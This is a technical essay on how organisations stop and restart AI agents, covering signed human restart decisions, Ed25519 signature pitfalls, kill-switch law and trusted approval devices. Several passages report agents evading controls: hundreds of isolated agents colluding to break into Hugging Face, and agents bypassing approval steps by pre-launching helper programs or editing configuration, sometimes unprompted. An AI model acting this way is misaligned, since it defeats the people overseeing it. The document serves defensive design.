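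Fernandez mentions that a company can add separation of duties, but his protocol does not include it, so his verifier would accept Alice's signature even if she had launched the agent. To enforce the separation, the system has to record who launched each agent, and the verifier has to compare that name with the signer's. The verifier can then reject the launcher's signature or accept it only alongside another principal's. The second option keeps the person who knows the agent best involved in the decision.

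Neither version works if the launcher can start a fresh copy of the agent with the same instructions and credentials, because the copy has a new identity and no open halt. The system should therefore tie a halt to the task and the credentials as well as to the running agent, and check for open halts before every launch.

In a company with one employee, the launcher and the principal are the same person. An accountant or a service provider could act as the second principal. Otherwise the owner can at least set a low payment limit for the first day after a restart.

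### When no principal is available

Separation of duties makes it harder to find someone who can sign. Suppose each of the three principals is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none can be reached is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If Alice launched the agent and may not sign, the chance rises to 0.1², or 1%. If the company requires two signatures out of three, the chance of not getting them is 2.8%. In practice the odds are worse, because people in one office sleep at the same hours and take the same holidays.

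The usual solution when a signer is unavailable is to have a deputy sign. The deputy needs their own key and registry entry before the halt happens. If Alice lends Bob her key instead, the record will wrongly name Alice as the signer. The company should also decide how long to wait for Alice before calling Bob. With a freshness window of 300 seconds, the original evidence will be too old to sign after a 15-minute wait, so the system will have to prepare new evidence for Bob.

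Some organisations also keep emergency access, often called break-glass access. For a halted agent, this could be an extra key in a safe that two managers must open together. The key should permit only a limited restart, and its use should alert every principal immediately. As in the lockout rule's exception, the managers first check that no regular principal is available, keep trying to reach the regular principals, and tell them what happened before they next work with the agent.

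Every emergency key is another key a thief can use, so a company should create one only if a long halt would do serious harm. The invoice agent probably doesn't need one, since a person can make urgent payments by hand. Stopping an agent requires no emergency key if any employee can already do it.

### What a stop must reach

A company may settle who can stop and restart an agent and still find that its stop does not work. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol he had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he retained, roughly 80% involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible but absent, he found that either the legal authority or the technical capacity to stop the system was missing.

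Perez found that the gap was usually legal or institutional when an incident caused informational, economic or societal harm, and usually technical when the harm was physical or the system was agentic. For example, a company may be able to take down a misleading chatbot in a minute, but nobody outside the company may be able to make it do so. With an agent, someone may have the authority to order a stop but no technical means of carrying it out.

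The 80% comes from collections of incidents, which mostly contain harm that happened. A stop that works early may leave nothing to report, so the figure is not the failure rate of stops in general. Judging whether a stop would have been possible is also partly guesswork, and two language models can make the same mistake. Still, the result for agents suggests that a company should test whether its stop works before it refines the list of people who may sign.

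The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026 is that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Turner reports that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that the organisation may also need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that agents may find weaknesses in the controls meant to contain them. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

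Stopping an agent starts with its credentials. The NCSC counts API keys (passwords that programs use), other access grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the range of things it can damage. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends that a stop revoke these credentials and isolate the agent, and that the switch sit outside the harness. A faulty or compromised harness might ignore an order to stop. The company should also check that revoking a key ends open sessions, since some services let a session continue after its key is revoked.

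A stop should also cover actions the agent has already queued. The invoice agent may have scheduled 30 payments for midnight with another program, which will send them whether or not the agent is running. The stop should hold these payments rather than delete them, because some are probably genuine and the rest are evidence. After the restart, a person can release them one at a time.

The agent may also have started child agents, for example one to read invoices and another to write to suppliers. If they have their own credentials, they can keep working after their parent halts. The system should record which agent started which, and pass the stop order down the whole tree. Leases also help, because a child that misses the order will still stop if its permission expires shortly after its parent's.

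A record of which agents started which does not always show every agent working together. Perez recounts that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Stopping one agent and the agents it started would have left hundreds running. To stop a group like this, the operator has to cut off something all the agents need, such as the model or the network.

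Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that very capable systems run across many machines, so unplugging one would not stop them. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automating the stop makes sense when 700 agents are acting faster than anyone can read. Speed is not a reason to automate the restart, which can wait for a person.

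### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez objects that the requirement rarely comes with enough detail to settle who may stop the system, when they may do so or what counts as a safe state. Article 14 also does not require a signed decision to restart the system.

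The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

The U.S. Congress has not enacted a rule on stopping AI. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a "full shutdown" capability, but the governor vetoed it. The current federal proposal, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The bill was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch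 Act*.

The bill would require these companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity data and confirm that it had complied. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and ended outside it.

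The bill's appeal rules treat a mistaken stop as less harmful than a failure to stop. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill has no separate procedure for restarting, and does not specify what evidence would justify lifting an order or who should examine that evidence once the company has fixed the fault.

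Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding stop requirements, and none gives a complete account of when operation may resume.

In June 2026, the US government had to improvise a way to restore access to two AI models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the company's most capable models, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez notes that the return depended on evidence, which current rules on stopping AI barely cover.

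## What the person signs

When Alice lets the invoice agent resume, her device turns the evidence and her decision into a string of bytes and signs it. Anything outside those bytes can change later without invalidating her signature, so the company should know exactly what they contain.

### The ten fields

Fernandez defines the Accountability Proof Block and its signature as

APB = (Eₛ, Dₕ, σₕ)

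σₕ = Sign(canon(Eₛ) ‖ canon(Dₕ))

Here Eₛ is the evidence block, Dₕ is the decision block and σₕ is a signature made with the principal's private key. The function canon puts a block into canonical form, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

The system fills in six evidence fields: a hash of the admission baseline, the drift score, the time of the halt, the event identifier, a hash of the agent's history up to the halt, and the cause, which comes from a fixed list of terms. The principal supplies four decision fields: identity, decision, reason and scope.

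The record leaves out some things Alice might assume it contains. It gives her agent's drift as 0.31 but has no field for the threshold of 0.20, so an auditor cannot tell from the record alone whether 0.31 was high. No field names the agent. The only time in the record is that of the halt, so it doesn't show whether she signed four minutes later or the following week. The verifier has the time the decision arrived, but that time is not part of the signed bytes.

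### The invoice agent's record

Suppose the system writes this evidence at 10:00:00 UTC on 6 October 2026. The time is in seconds since the start of 1970, and the two hashes are cut from 64 characters to four.

```
{
  "event_id": "3f2b8c1e-7d40-4a95-9c6e-51d0a2e8b734",
  "halted_at": 1791280800.0,
  "cause": "drift",
  "drift": 0.310,
  "baseline_hash": "9c1f",
  "history_hash": "e07a"
}
```

Alice finds that the odd payments did have purchase orders, which a colleague had filed late. She enters her decision:

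```
{
  "principal": "alice",
  "decision": "RESUME",
  "scope": "invoices under 500 euros only",
  "rationale": "purchase orders were filed late"
}
```

Her device now applies the rules that Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, set out for canonical JSON. The result is a single line with the fields of each block in alphabetical order, broken here only to fit the page:

```
{"baseline_hash":"9c1f","cause":"drift","drift":0.31,
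"event_id":"3f2b8c1e-7d40-4a95-9c6e-51d0a2e8b734",
"halted_at":1791280800,"history_hash":"e07a"}
{"decision":"RESUME","principal":"alice",
"rationale":"purchase orders were filed late",
"scope":"invoices under 500 euros only"}
```

Ed25519 signs this line, which I will call *m*, using points on an elliptic curve. A program can add these points together, and can therefore multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. Everyone uses the same starting point B. Alice's private key yields a secret number *s*, and her public key is the point A = *s*B. Her device signs in three steps:

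1. It derives a second secret number *r* from her private key and the message, and computes R = *r*B.
2. It hashes R, A and the message together to get a number *h*.
3. It computes S = *r* + *hs*, keeping only the remainder after division by L, a fixed prime slightly larger than 2²⁵².

The signature is the pair (R, S). The verifier computes *h* for itself and checks whether

SB = R + *h*A.

This holds for a genuine signature because SB = (*r* + *hs*)B = *r*B + *h*(*s*B) = R + *h*A.

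Suppose someone changes the drift from 0.31 to 0.21 to make the halt look milder. In the canonical line, one byte changes from 33 to 32 in hexadecimal. The hash of the new line is an unrelated number *h*′, while S still contains the old *h*, so the two sides of the equation no longer match. To repair the signature, the attacker would need S′ = *r* + *h*′*s*, but only Alice's device holds *r* and *s*.

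### Encoding errors

The verifier must reproduce Alice's line byte for byte, and numbers often make it fail. Python writes the time above as `1791280800.0`, whereas RFC 8785 requires `1791280800`. Both write the drift as `0.31`. A verifier that used Python's format would accept a halt recorded at `1791280800.25` but reject one recorded on a whole second, so a developer who tried only a few examples might never notice the fault.

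The mismatch in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also comes from Python's number format. Kodathala and colleagues class it as a disagreement between two programs, which is less serious than a collision, where two different actions would share one hash. The toolkit fails closed (it refuses the action when the hashes differ), but staff who see valid approvals fail may be tempted to switch the check off.

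RFC 8785 can also give different values the same bytes. Rundgren and colleagues list zero and minus zero as separate floating-point values that both become `0`, which contradicts Fernandez's claim in Lemma 4.4 that different field values always produce different bytes. This is harmless for a drift score, but large whole numbers are more dangerous. A program that stores them as standard floating-point values reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. If a record held supplier account numbers in this form, one approval could fit two accounts. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

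Key order causes fewer problems, though programmers can still get it wrong. Fernandez's code calls the drift field `D_hat`, which RFC 8785 sorts before `cause` because capital letters come before lower-case ones. A dictionary would put it after. He also says the keys are sorted by Unicode code point, but the standard sorts them by UTF-16 code unit. The two orders differ only for unusual characters such as emoji, so his field names sort the same either way.

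Alice's reason is free text, and text that looks identical on screen can be stored as different bytes. For example, the ü in a supplier called Müller can be one character, or a u followed by a separate mark for the dots. RFC 8785 does not convert one form to the other, so if the company's database later does, an old signature will stop verifying.

Repeated field names could allow an attack. Suppose Alice signs `"decision":"DENY"` and an interceptor inserts `"decision":"RESUME"` before it. If the verifier's software keeps the last value it reads, it recovers the line Alice signed and accepts the signature. If the program that restarts the agent then reads the record again and keeps the first value, it resumes the agent. RFC 8785 forbids repeated names, and the verifier has to enforce this before it checks the signature. The restart program should also use the data the verifier checked instead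 of reading the original message again.

### Joining and labelling the fields

Joining pieces of text can hide where one ends and the next begins. If a system joined a halt number and a random value without a separator, halt 1 with value 23 would give the same bytes as halt 12 with value 3. Kodathala and colleagues include this ambiguity among their attacks and avoid it by putting the values in named fields of one canonical JSON object. Fernandez joins two complete JSON objects, which is also unambiguous because a JSON parser can tell where the first object ends, even if Alice types a brace in her reason.

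His formula lacks a label stating what the signature is for. If Alice uses the same key to sign documents in a purchasing system, an attacker could submit a document there with the same bytes as a resume decision, and her signature on it would be valid for the invoice agent. The system by Kodathala and colleagues includes the tag `ASU-APPROVAL-v2` in what the person signs. The company could add a similar field to the decision block, such as `"type":"halt-decision-v1"`, and require every other system that uses the key to label its messages differently. The version number prevents a later program from reading an old decision under new rules.

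The signed bytes also leave out the number of signatures required. In Fernandez's version for several principals, Alice signs the same line whether she decides alone or Bob must agree too. If she signs on the understanding that Bob will check her decision, someone could submit her signature alone as a single-principal record. The verifier should therefore take the required number from the company's settings, never from the submitted record. Adding the number to the signed bytes would also let an auditor see how many signatures Alice had been told were required.

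### A shared secret on the resume request

Many approval systems don't use a personal key. AgentField's *Human approval gates in 20 lines* describes a refund agent that pauses before paying out $4,000. To resume it, the reviewer's service sends a message with three fields: a request number, a decision and feedback. The service attaches an HMAC, a common type of message authentication code. The control plane, which manages the agents, checks the HMAC using a secret it shares with the service.

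The message does not name the approver, and every reviewer's decision carries a code made with the same secret. Any program or administrator with read access to the secret can write `"decision":"approved"` and attach a correct code. The header that carries the code has "Signature" in its name, which could mislead an auditor into thinking a particular person signed.

Adding Alice's name to the message would not help, since anyone with the secret could add it too. The company could give each reviewer a separate secret, but the control plane would need a copy of each one to check the codes. It could then forge any reviewer's approval. With a signature, the control plane needs only Alice's public key to check it.

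AgentField handles encoding simply because its code covers the exact bytes of the message, so the receiver does not have to rebuild them. A company that uses signatures can do the same by storing Alice's signature with the exact line she signed. An auditor could then check the signature against the original bytes even if the company's software had since changed how it writes numbers.

### The forgery theorem

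Under Fernandez's forgery theorem, a compromised system process has only a negligible chance of producing a record that verifies in a registered principal's name. The theorem assumes that Ed25519 signatures cannot be forged, even by an attacker who has seen signatures on messages of their own choosing. Fernandez cites the scheme's original paper and a textbook for this. Brendel, Cremers and colleagues pointed out in *The Provable Security of Ed25519* (2021) that the original papers neither stated the property precisely nor proved it, and they gave the first detailed proof. Their proof assumes that nobody can work out the secret number from a public key, and that the hash function behaves like a random one. The theorem therefore stands, with better support than Fernandez cites. The theorem also requires that the attacker cannot alter the registry, because an attacker who replaced Alice's public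 key with their own could sign records in her name without forging anything.

An unforgeable signature scheme can still allow a second valid signature on the same message. The original version of Ed25519 accepts S + L in place of S, because L times B is the curve's zero point and adding it changes nothing. Anyone who sees Alice's signature can make this change. Brendel and colleagues describe how attackers used a similar weakness against Mt. Gox, a Bitcoin exchange. The recipient of a payment altered its signature before the payment reached the public ledger, then claimed that the payment had failed. The exchange searched for the original signature, did not find it, and paid again.

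With Fernandez's verifier, an attacker gains nothing by altering a signature, because the verifier detects repeated decisions by their event identifier. A system that detected repeats by signature would accept the same decision again if its signature had been altered. The version of Ed25519 standardised by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) rejects any signature whose S value is L or more.

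### Why the key's owner is different

Fernandez's non-repudiation theorem is meant to stop Alice from disowning a decision she signed. It states that, given a valid record, no efficient adversary can find a different decision on the same evidence that also verifies under the same public key.

Alice herself can easily sign two conflicting decisions for the same event. She signs "resume", then puts "deny" in the decision block and signs again. Both signatures are valid, but the verifier acts on whichever record arrives first and rejects the other because both contain the same event identifier. A court that later received both records could not tell from the signatures which one Alice made first, because neither record contains a signing time. The company would need a log of accepted decisions that it could not rewrite itself.

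The proof avoids this case by keeping the signature fixed and changing only the decision. It then relies on unforgeability, which is the wrong property. Unforgeability protects against an attacker who lacks the private key, and its definition assumes that an honest party generated the key pair. In repudiation, the attacker is the key's owner, who knows the private key and may have chosen the public key dishonestly. To rule this out, Fernandez needs what Brendel and colleagues call message-bound security, which means that a signature is valid for only one message even if the signer chose the key maliciously. Neither the original Ed25519 nor the IETF version has this property.

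### Keys that fit every message

In Lemma 4.7, Fernandez makes the related claim that nobody can efficiently produce a record whose signature verifies under two registered public keys. He argues that finding two such keys would require solving the mathematical problem that protects private keys. This is false for a few unusual keys.

The curve has 8L points. Eight of them have small order, which here means that multiplying the point by eight gives zero. In the form of Ed25519 that Brendel and colleagues analyse, the verifier multiplies both sides of its equation by eight:

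8SB = 8R + 8*h*A.

If A is a point of small order, then 8*h*A is zero whatever *h* is, so the equation no longer depends on the message. Anyone can pick a number S, set R = SB, and get a signature that is valid for every message. It is also valid under every other public key of small order, so two principals with such keys would be a counterexample to the lemma.

Normal key generation never produces these keys, so they don't put Alice at risk if she uses ordinary software. But a principal could register one deliberately. Suppose Carol does so and then signs "resume". When the payments go wrong, she can show that the same signature is also valid for "deny". She can also correctly say that anyone who had seen her public key could have made the signature.

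Rejecting any public key whose order is not L fixes this. With a key of order L, one signature can fit two messages only if their values of *h* leave the same remainder on division by L, and finding two such messages is infeasible. Brendel and colleagues prove that the checks in LibSodium, a widely used cryptographic library, give message-bound security and also prevent one signature from fitting two maliciously chosen keys. None of the five checks in Fernandez's verifier concerns the order of a key. The company should test each key's order when it registers a principal and use a verifier that repeats the test.

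The cryptocurrency Monero needed a similar repair in 2017. According to *Double Public Key Signing Function Oracle Attack on EdDSA Software Implementations* (2023), a flaw in its use of Ed25519 let users bypass its protection against double spending, and the developers fixed it by checking the order of the key.

Two honest verifiers can also disagree about one signature. Cinal and Sobolewski (2025) explain in *On cofactored verification of EdDSA signatures* that current standards allow the verification equation with or without the multiplication by eight. A dishonest signer can add a point of small order to R before computing *h* and S. Multiplying by eight removes the extra point, so a verifier that multiplies accepts the signature, while one that doesn't rejects it. Carol could use this to sign a decision that restarts the agent but fails the auditor's check.

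*Taming the Many EdDSAs* (Nikolaenko, Garillot and Chalkias, 2023) describes exploitable inconsistencies of this sort between the standards' recommendations and actual Ed25519 software. The company and its auditor should therefore agree on one verification rule and keep a note of it with the records. LibSodium's rule, as Brendel and colleagues describe it, also requires R to have order L, so it rejects Carol's altered signature.

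### What the 1,800 tampered records tested

Fernandez supports both theorems with the tampering experiment, in which his verifier rejected all 1,800 altered or replayed records. He first confirmed that the verifier accepted the 200 originals. In five of the nine attacks, he kept the old signature but changed one evidence field: the baseline hash, the drift score, the time, the history hash or the cause. In two more, he replaced the signature with random bytes or with one from an unregistered key. In the last two, he replaced the principal's name with another registered name, or submitted unaltered records 360 seconds after the halt, past the 300-second limit.

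Each attack works or fails for the same reason on every record, so 200 repetitions provide little more evidence than one. The result amounts to nine passed tests of the code.

Those tests never changed the event identifier, the reason, the scope or the decision, although an interceptor would most want to change "deny" to "resume". The signature covers the decision, so Fernandez's verifier would almost certainly reject that change, but a test for it takes one line of code and would catch a future programmer's mistake.

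The experiment provides even less evidence about the design, because every principal in it had an honestly generated key and signed once. Lemma 4.7 concerns one unchanged message under two keys. Fernandez counts the swapped name as evidence for the lemma, but the name is part of the signed message, so the swap changed both the message and the key used to check it. A proper test of the lemma would register two keys of small order. A second test, in which a principal signs two decisions for the same halt, would show what non-repudiation does not settle.

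### HARP's Decision object

HARP Protocol's *HARP-CORE Specification*, a draft standard for human approval of agent actions, uses a similar signature to approve an action before the agent carries it out, whereas Alice decides about an agent that has already stopped. The software writes the proposed action as an "artifact" in canonical JSON and hashes it. The user's phone then signs a Decision object containing that hash, using an Ed25519 signature that covers every field of the Decision except the signature itself.

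| Part of the decision | Fernandez's APB | HARP's Decision |
|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | Six evidence fields | SHA-256 hash of the proposed action |
| Who decided | Principal's identity | Identifier of the signing key |
| Possible answers | Resume, deny or recalibrate | Approve or reject |
| Scope | Free text | Once, until a set time, or for one session |
| Time | Time of the halt | Expiry time |
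| Protection against reuse | Event identifier | Request identifier and a random value |

HARP's scope is easier to enforce because software can check all three options. These options control only how often or how long the approval applies, while the amount and the payee belong in the artifact. Alice's "invoices under 500 euros only" is more useful to a person, but to enforce it, a company should put her limit in a separate numeric field and have the harness block any larger payment.

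HARP also requires a comparison that Fernandez's five checks lack. Before acting, the enforcing software computes the hash of the action itself and does not proceed if it differs from the hash in the Decision. Fernandez's verifier confirms that Alice signed a certain evidence block, but does not compare that block with the halt awaiting a decision. The company should add this comparison so that a genuine decision about one halted agent cannot release another.

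HARP Protocol is stricter about encoding than Fernandez. It discourages decimal numbers, recommends writing them as text, and requires developers to run a published set of test examples. But `"0.31"` and `"0.310"` are different strings, so the company would have to fix the number of decimal places.

### Signing with a passkey

Alice may already have a suitable key on her phone. A passkey is a key pair for signing in to one website, and it works through a web standard called WebAuthn. When she signs in, the site sends a challenge, normally a random value, and her phone signs it. Kodathala and colleagues use the challenge to carry a decision. Their server computes

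challenge = SHA-256(canon({tag, digest, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest})).

The digest is the hash of the canonical action, and the tag is the label described earlier. The approval identifier and the nonce, a random value, distinguish this request from others. The last field is empty unless the user also chooses to allow similar actions in future.

For the invoice agent, the digest would be the hash of Alice's canonical line, so she has to enter her decision, reason and scope before the server can create the challenge. Her browser puts the challenge and the website's address into a file called the client data. After she provides her fingerprint or PIN, the phone signs some data of its own together with a hash of the client data. An auditor later hashes Alice's line from the stored record, rebuilds the challenge, confirms that the client data contains it, and checks the signature with her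 public key.

A passkey signature does not fit Fernandez's formula, in which the principal signs the two blocks directly. A passkey signs only data in WebAuthn's format, which includes the blocks as a hash of a hash. A company that uses passkeys has to change the verifier and keep the client data and the phone's data with each record, because the verifier needs both to check the signature. Many passkeys also use a signature scheme other than Ed25519, so the registry should record each principal's scheme.

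The website's address in the signed data prevents another site from obtaining a usable signature, but it does not prevent misuse by the company's own site. Suppose Alice signs in to that site with the same passkey she uses for approvals, and an attacker has taken the site over. The attacker could replace the random sign-in challenge with the challenge for a "resume" decision. Alice would unlock her phone to sign in and unknowingly approve the restart. The label in the challenge would not warn her, because the phone does not display the challenge, and a hash looks random anyway. The company can prevent this particular attack by giving approvals their own web address and a passkey used only for them.

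## Identifying principals and keeping their keys from the agent

Anyone with the public key can check which key signed the invoice agent's record. But to treat the record as Alice's decision, the company also has to know that she controls the key and has authority over halts.

The evidence that Alice controls the key comes from an identity check when she enrolled it and from the device that has stored it securely since. Her authority comes from being appointed to a role. The PKI Consortium, an industry body for public-key systems, recommends recording the identity of each person assigned to a key-management role, along with the role, the date, their confirmed skills and their acknowledgement of the responsibilities. A similar record for Alice should also state which agents she may restart and up to what payment limit. NIST's guidance on key management covers the policy documents in which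 a company would set out such rules.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. If a thief has Alice's phone and PIN, the thief can sign with her key, which she no longer controls. If she moved to marketing in May and nobody updated the registry, she still controls the key but has lost the authority to use it.

### The first enrolment

Alice's phone should generate the key pair itself and send only the public key to the registry, so that the private key never has to leave the phone. HARP's draft key-management specification requires a secure random number generator and, where the device has one, a hardware-backed key store.

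HARP's software records a key identifier, the public key, a device identifier and the time of creation. None of these identifies a person, and the device identifier should be a random value that reveals nothing about the owner. The company therefore has to add Alice's name, and should record who checked her identity and how. For three principals in one office, a colleague who knows them can check their identities in person.

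Enrolment must also prevent anyone else from registering their own key under Alice's name. Fernandez tested a registry that held the wrong public key for Alice, and his verifier rejected all 1,000 decisions she signed. He presents this as a model of key substitution, but he tested only signatures made with Alice's real key, not those an attacker would make with the substituted key.

The signed "recalibrate" that changes the registry has no field for a new key, so the company should put the key's fingerprint in the scope, where the signature covers it. The company should also require at least as many signatures for a registry change as for any other decision. If a restart needed two signatures but a registry change needed only one, a thief with Alice's key could enrol an invented colleague and then sign the restart as both people.

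The first entries are harder to protect because no principal exists yet to approve them. The company should make them before the agent receives any credentials, on a machine the agent has never used, with Alice, Bob and Carol in the room. HARP recommends displaying a SHA-256 fingerprint of each public key during pairing. Each principal can compare the fingerprint on the phone with the one in the registry. All three can then sign a hash of the finished registry and keep a copy away from the agent's systems, so an auditor can later detect a changed entry.

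HARP also permits pairing by QR code but does not specify which device displays the code. If the phone displays its public key, the agent can read the code without causing harm. If the agent's machine displays a secret enrolment code, the agent can use it first and enrol its own key.

### Approvals that pass through the agent's machine

HARP's introduction criticises the practice of approving a coding agent's work by clicking a button in the same editor the agent controls. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent with command-line access could get around the approval step by starting a second program in advance, which supplies the approval while the agent is paused. An agent that can edit the configuration files could turn the approval step off. The researchers also found that current models often get past an approval step unprompted when they can reach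 the channel it depends on.

Storing Alice's private key on that machine is no better. Even if the key is in a locked file, Alice has to unlock it to sign, and an agent that controls the machine can wait until she does and then use the key.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no cleverer exchange of messages would solve this. Their model has a person, a service that must decide whether to accept an approval, and a platform that the agent controls. All messages between the person and the service pass through the platform. They ask for two properties:

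- **Completeness:** the service accepts an approval that an honest person gives when nobody interferes.
- **Approval-binding:** the service never accepts an approval for a message unless the person saw a request for that message and approved it.

Their Theorem 4 states that no protocol in this setting has both. To see why, suppose that the agent runs a program that follows the steps the protocol prescribes for Alice, and passes it everything the service sends for her. The program enrols, receives the request to restart, and answers "yes", all without Alice seeing anything. The service receives exactly the messages it would have received from Alice, so a complete protocol has to accept them.

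The theorem assumes that Alice and the service share no secret at the start. A password agreed in person would break that assumption but would hardly help, since the agent could read the password as she typed it and attach it to a different decision. The theorem also assumes that the agent fully controls the platform. It shows that nobody can rely on the protocol to tell false approvals on a shared machine from true ones, not that every approval there is false.

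The service must be trustworthy and outside the agent's control. If the invoice agent can change the verifier, it can skip the signature check, and giving Alice a better device would not prevent this. The company should use a separate system to run the verifier, the registry and the control that releases the agent.

### What a separate device has to provide

A solution requires what Breckenridge and colleagues call a trusted entity, an honest party that the agent doesn't control. This will usually be a device in Alice's hand, but it could be a place, such as a bank branch. Having one isn't sufficient. By their Theorem 7, a protocol with both properties exists if and only if the device has suitable channels to both the person and the service.

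The device must either show the person something the agent cannot read or receive something from her that the agent cannot forge. It must also either receive something from the service that the agent cannot read or send the service something the agent cannot forge. The agent can still block messages in every case, so the theorem's conditions protect against false approvals but cannot guarantee that a genuine approval arrives.

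The proof includes a working procedure for each possibility. If Alice's device has a keypad that software cannot operate, she types her decision on it and the device signs what she typed. If the device has a private screen but no reliable buttons, it can show her the decision with a fresh random code. She enters both on her laptop, which passes them back, and the device signs only if the code belongs to that decision. The agent cannot approve anything by itself because it hasn't seen the code, and once Alice has typed it, the code works only for the decision she saw.

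Enrolment also has two versions. If the device can send messages that the agent cannot alter, it sends its public key and the service registers it. If only messages from the service to the device are protected, the service sends the device a temporary secret key that the agent cannot read. The device signs its public key with this temporary key, and the service registers the public key that carries the correct signature.

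The proofs assume that signatures cannot be forged and random values cannot be guessed. Breckenridge and colleagues leave a version with explicit probabilities to future work. The theorem also assumes that the channels exist, and whether a real device has them matters more in practice.

### Attestation and people who delegate

A remote service cannot see where a key came from. Attestation provides evidence through a statement, signed by the device, that the key originated inside it. The service can trace the signature to the manufacturer. The statement can also show whether the owner can extract the key. Breckenridge and colleagues call a key that the owner cannot extract "encumbered".

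Without attestation, the service may be communicating with a program that the agent wrote. With an attested key, the device can sign messages to the service, and the service can encrypt messages to the device. But if the owner can extract the key, both channels are safe only as long as she keeps it secret.

Alice may not want to keep her key from the agent. Suppose she is tired of night-time calls about the invoice agent, so she copies her private key to the agent's machine and adds a script that approves every restart. The records still verify, and after a bad payment she can claim that the agent stole the key. Breckenridge and colleagues call a system "weak" if it works only with an honest person and "strong" if it also withstands someone who tries to delegate their approval like this. A strong system needs an attested key that the owner cannot extract.

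Even then, Alice can approve everything without reading it. She could also build a device to press the button, but the model excludes this because building one is a significant barrier. Or she could hand her phone to a colleague, which only a biometric check on every approval would prevent. Phones can store several fingerprints, so a successful check shows only that an enrolled finger unlocked the key.

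Breckenridge and colleagues say that a trusted entity must be able to attest to its key, but Theorem 7 requires only a protected channel. If an administrator watches Alice's phone generate a key and copies the public key from its screen, the company has such a channel for enrolment without any attestation. However, the administrator cannot see whether Alice can later export the key. A small company that trusts its principals may accept this risk, but one that has to satisfy a regulator probably shouldn't.

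### Countersign, a phone prototype

Breckenridge and colleagues built an app called Countersign to show that an ordinary phone can meet the strong standard. When Alice enrols, the service sends a fresh challenge, and the app generates a key in the phone's secure hardware and returns the public key with evidence that the phone is running the genuine app. To approve an action, Alice reads it on the phone and confirms with her fingerprint or face. The key then signs the exact bytes on the screen.

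For the invoice agent, Alice could enter her decision, reason and scope on her laptop and confirm them on the phone. Since Countersign signs what it displays, she would see the raw canonical line unless the company changed the format on both sides.

The Android and iPhone versions give the service different evidence. On Android, secure hardware enforces the biometric check before each use of the key, and the key's certificate records this. Google's Play Integrity service also attests to the integrity of the app and the operating system. On an iPhone, the key that Apple attests cannot require a biometric check. Countersign therefore creates a second key that does require one, and signs its public half with the attested key. The service has to trust the app that this second key requires the check. Apple also provides no evidence about whether someone has jailbroken the phone (removed the operating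 system's restrictions).

Neither version detects every later compromise. On Android, the app requests a fresh Play Integrity verdict with each approval, but the verdict cannot reveal an attack on the core of the operating system since the phone last started. On an iPhone, an attack at any time after enrolment can go undetected. An outage at Google or Apple can also block new enrolments, and presumably Android approvals, since each approval needs a fresh verdict.

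The core logic is about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app, so a company could realistically build something similar. The theorem proves that the protocol is secure if the channels exist, but not that Countersign itself is secure. The argument that a phone provides these channels depends on trusting Apple's or Google's hardware and software.

### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues apply the same criteria to other devices. In the table below, a trusted display is one the agent cannot imitate or draw over, and a trusted input is a button or sensor that software cannot operate.

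| Device | Trusted display | Trusted input | Attested key | Owner cannot extract key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a bank token with a screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax hardware wallet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X with a key made from a recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| FIDO2 security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
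| Phone with Countersign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Phone with World app | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Phone with push-approval app | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
| Authenticator app that generates codes | No | No | No | No | Neither |
| Code by SMS or email | No | No | No | No | Neither |

The screenless security key protects its private key very well, but it still fails because it signs whatever the computer sends. The agent could display "deny" on Alice's laptop, send "resume" to the key, and wait for her to tap it. The passkey approvals described earlier have the same gap if Alice reads the request on a machine the agent controls.

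Hardware wallets have a screen and buttons, but the owner can normally restore the keys from a recovery phrase, which Alice could type into software on the agent's machine. To get the strong rating, Ledger's devices would need a purpose-built app that uses another key, so the table describes what the hardware can support rather than what the company can buy today.

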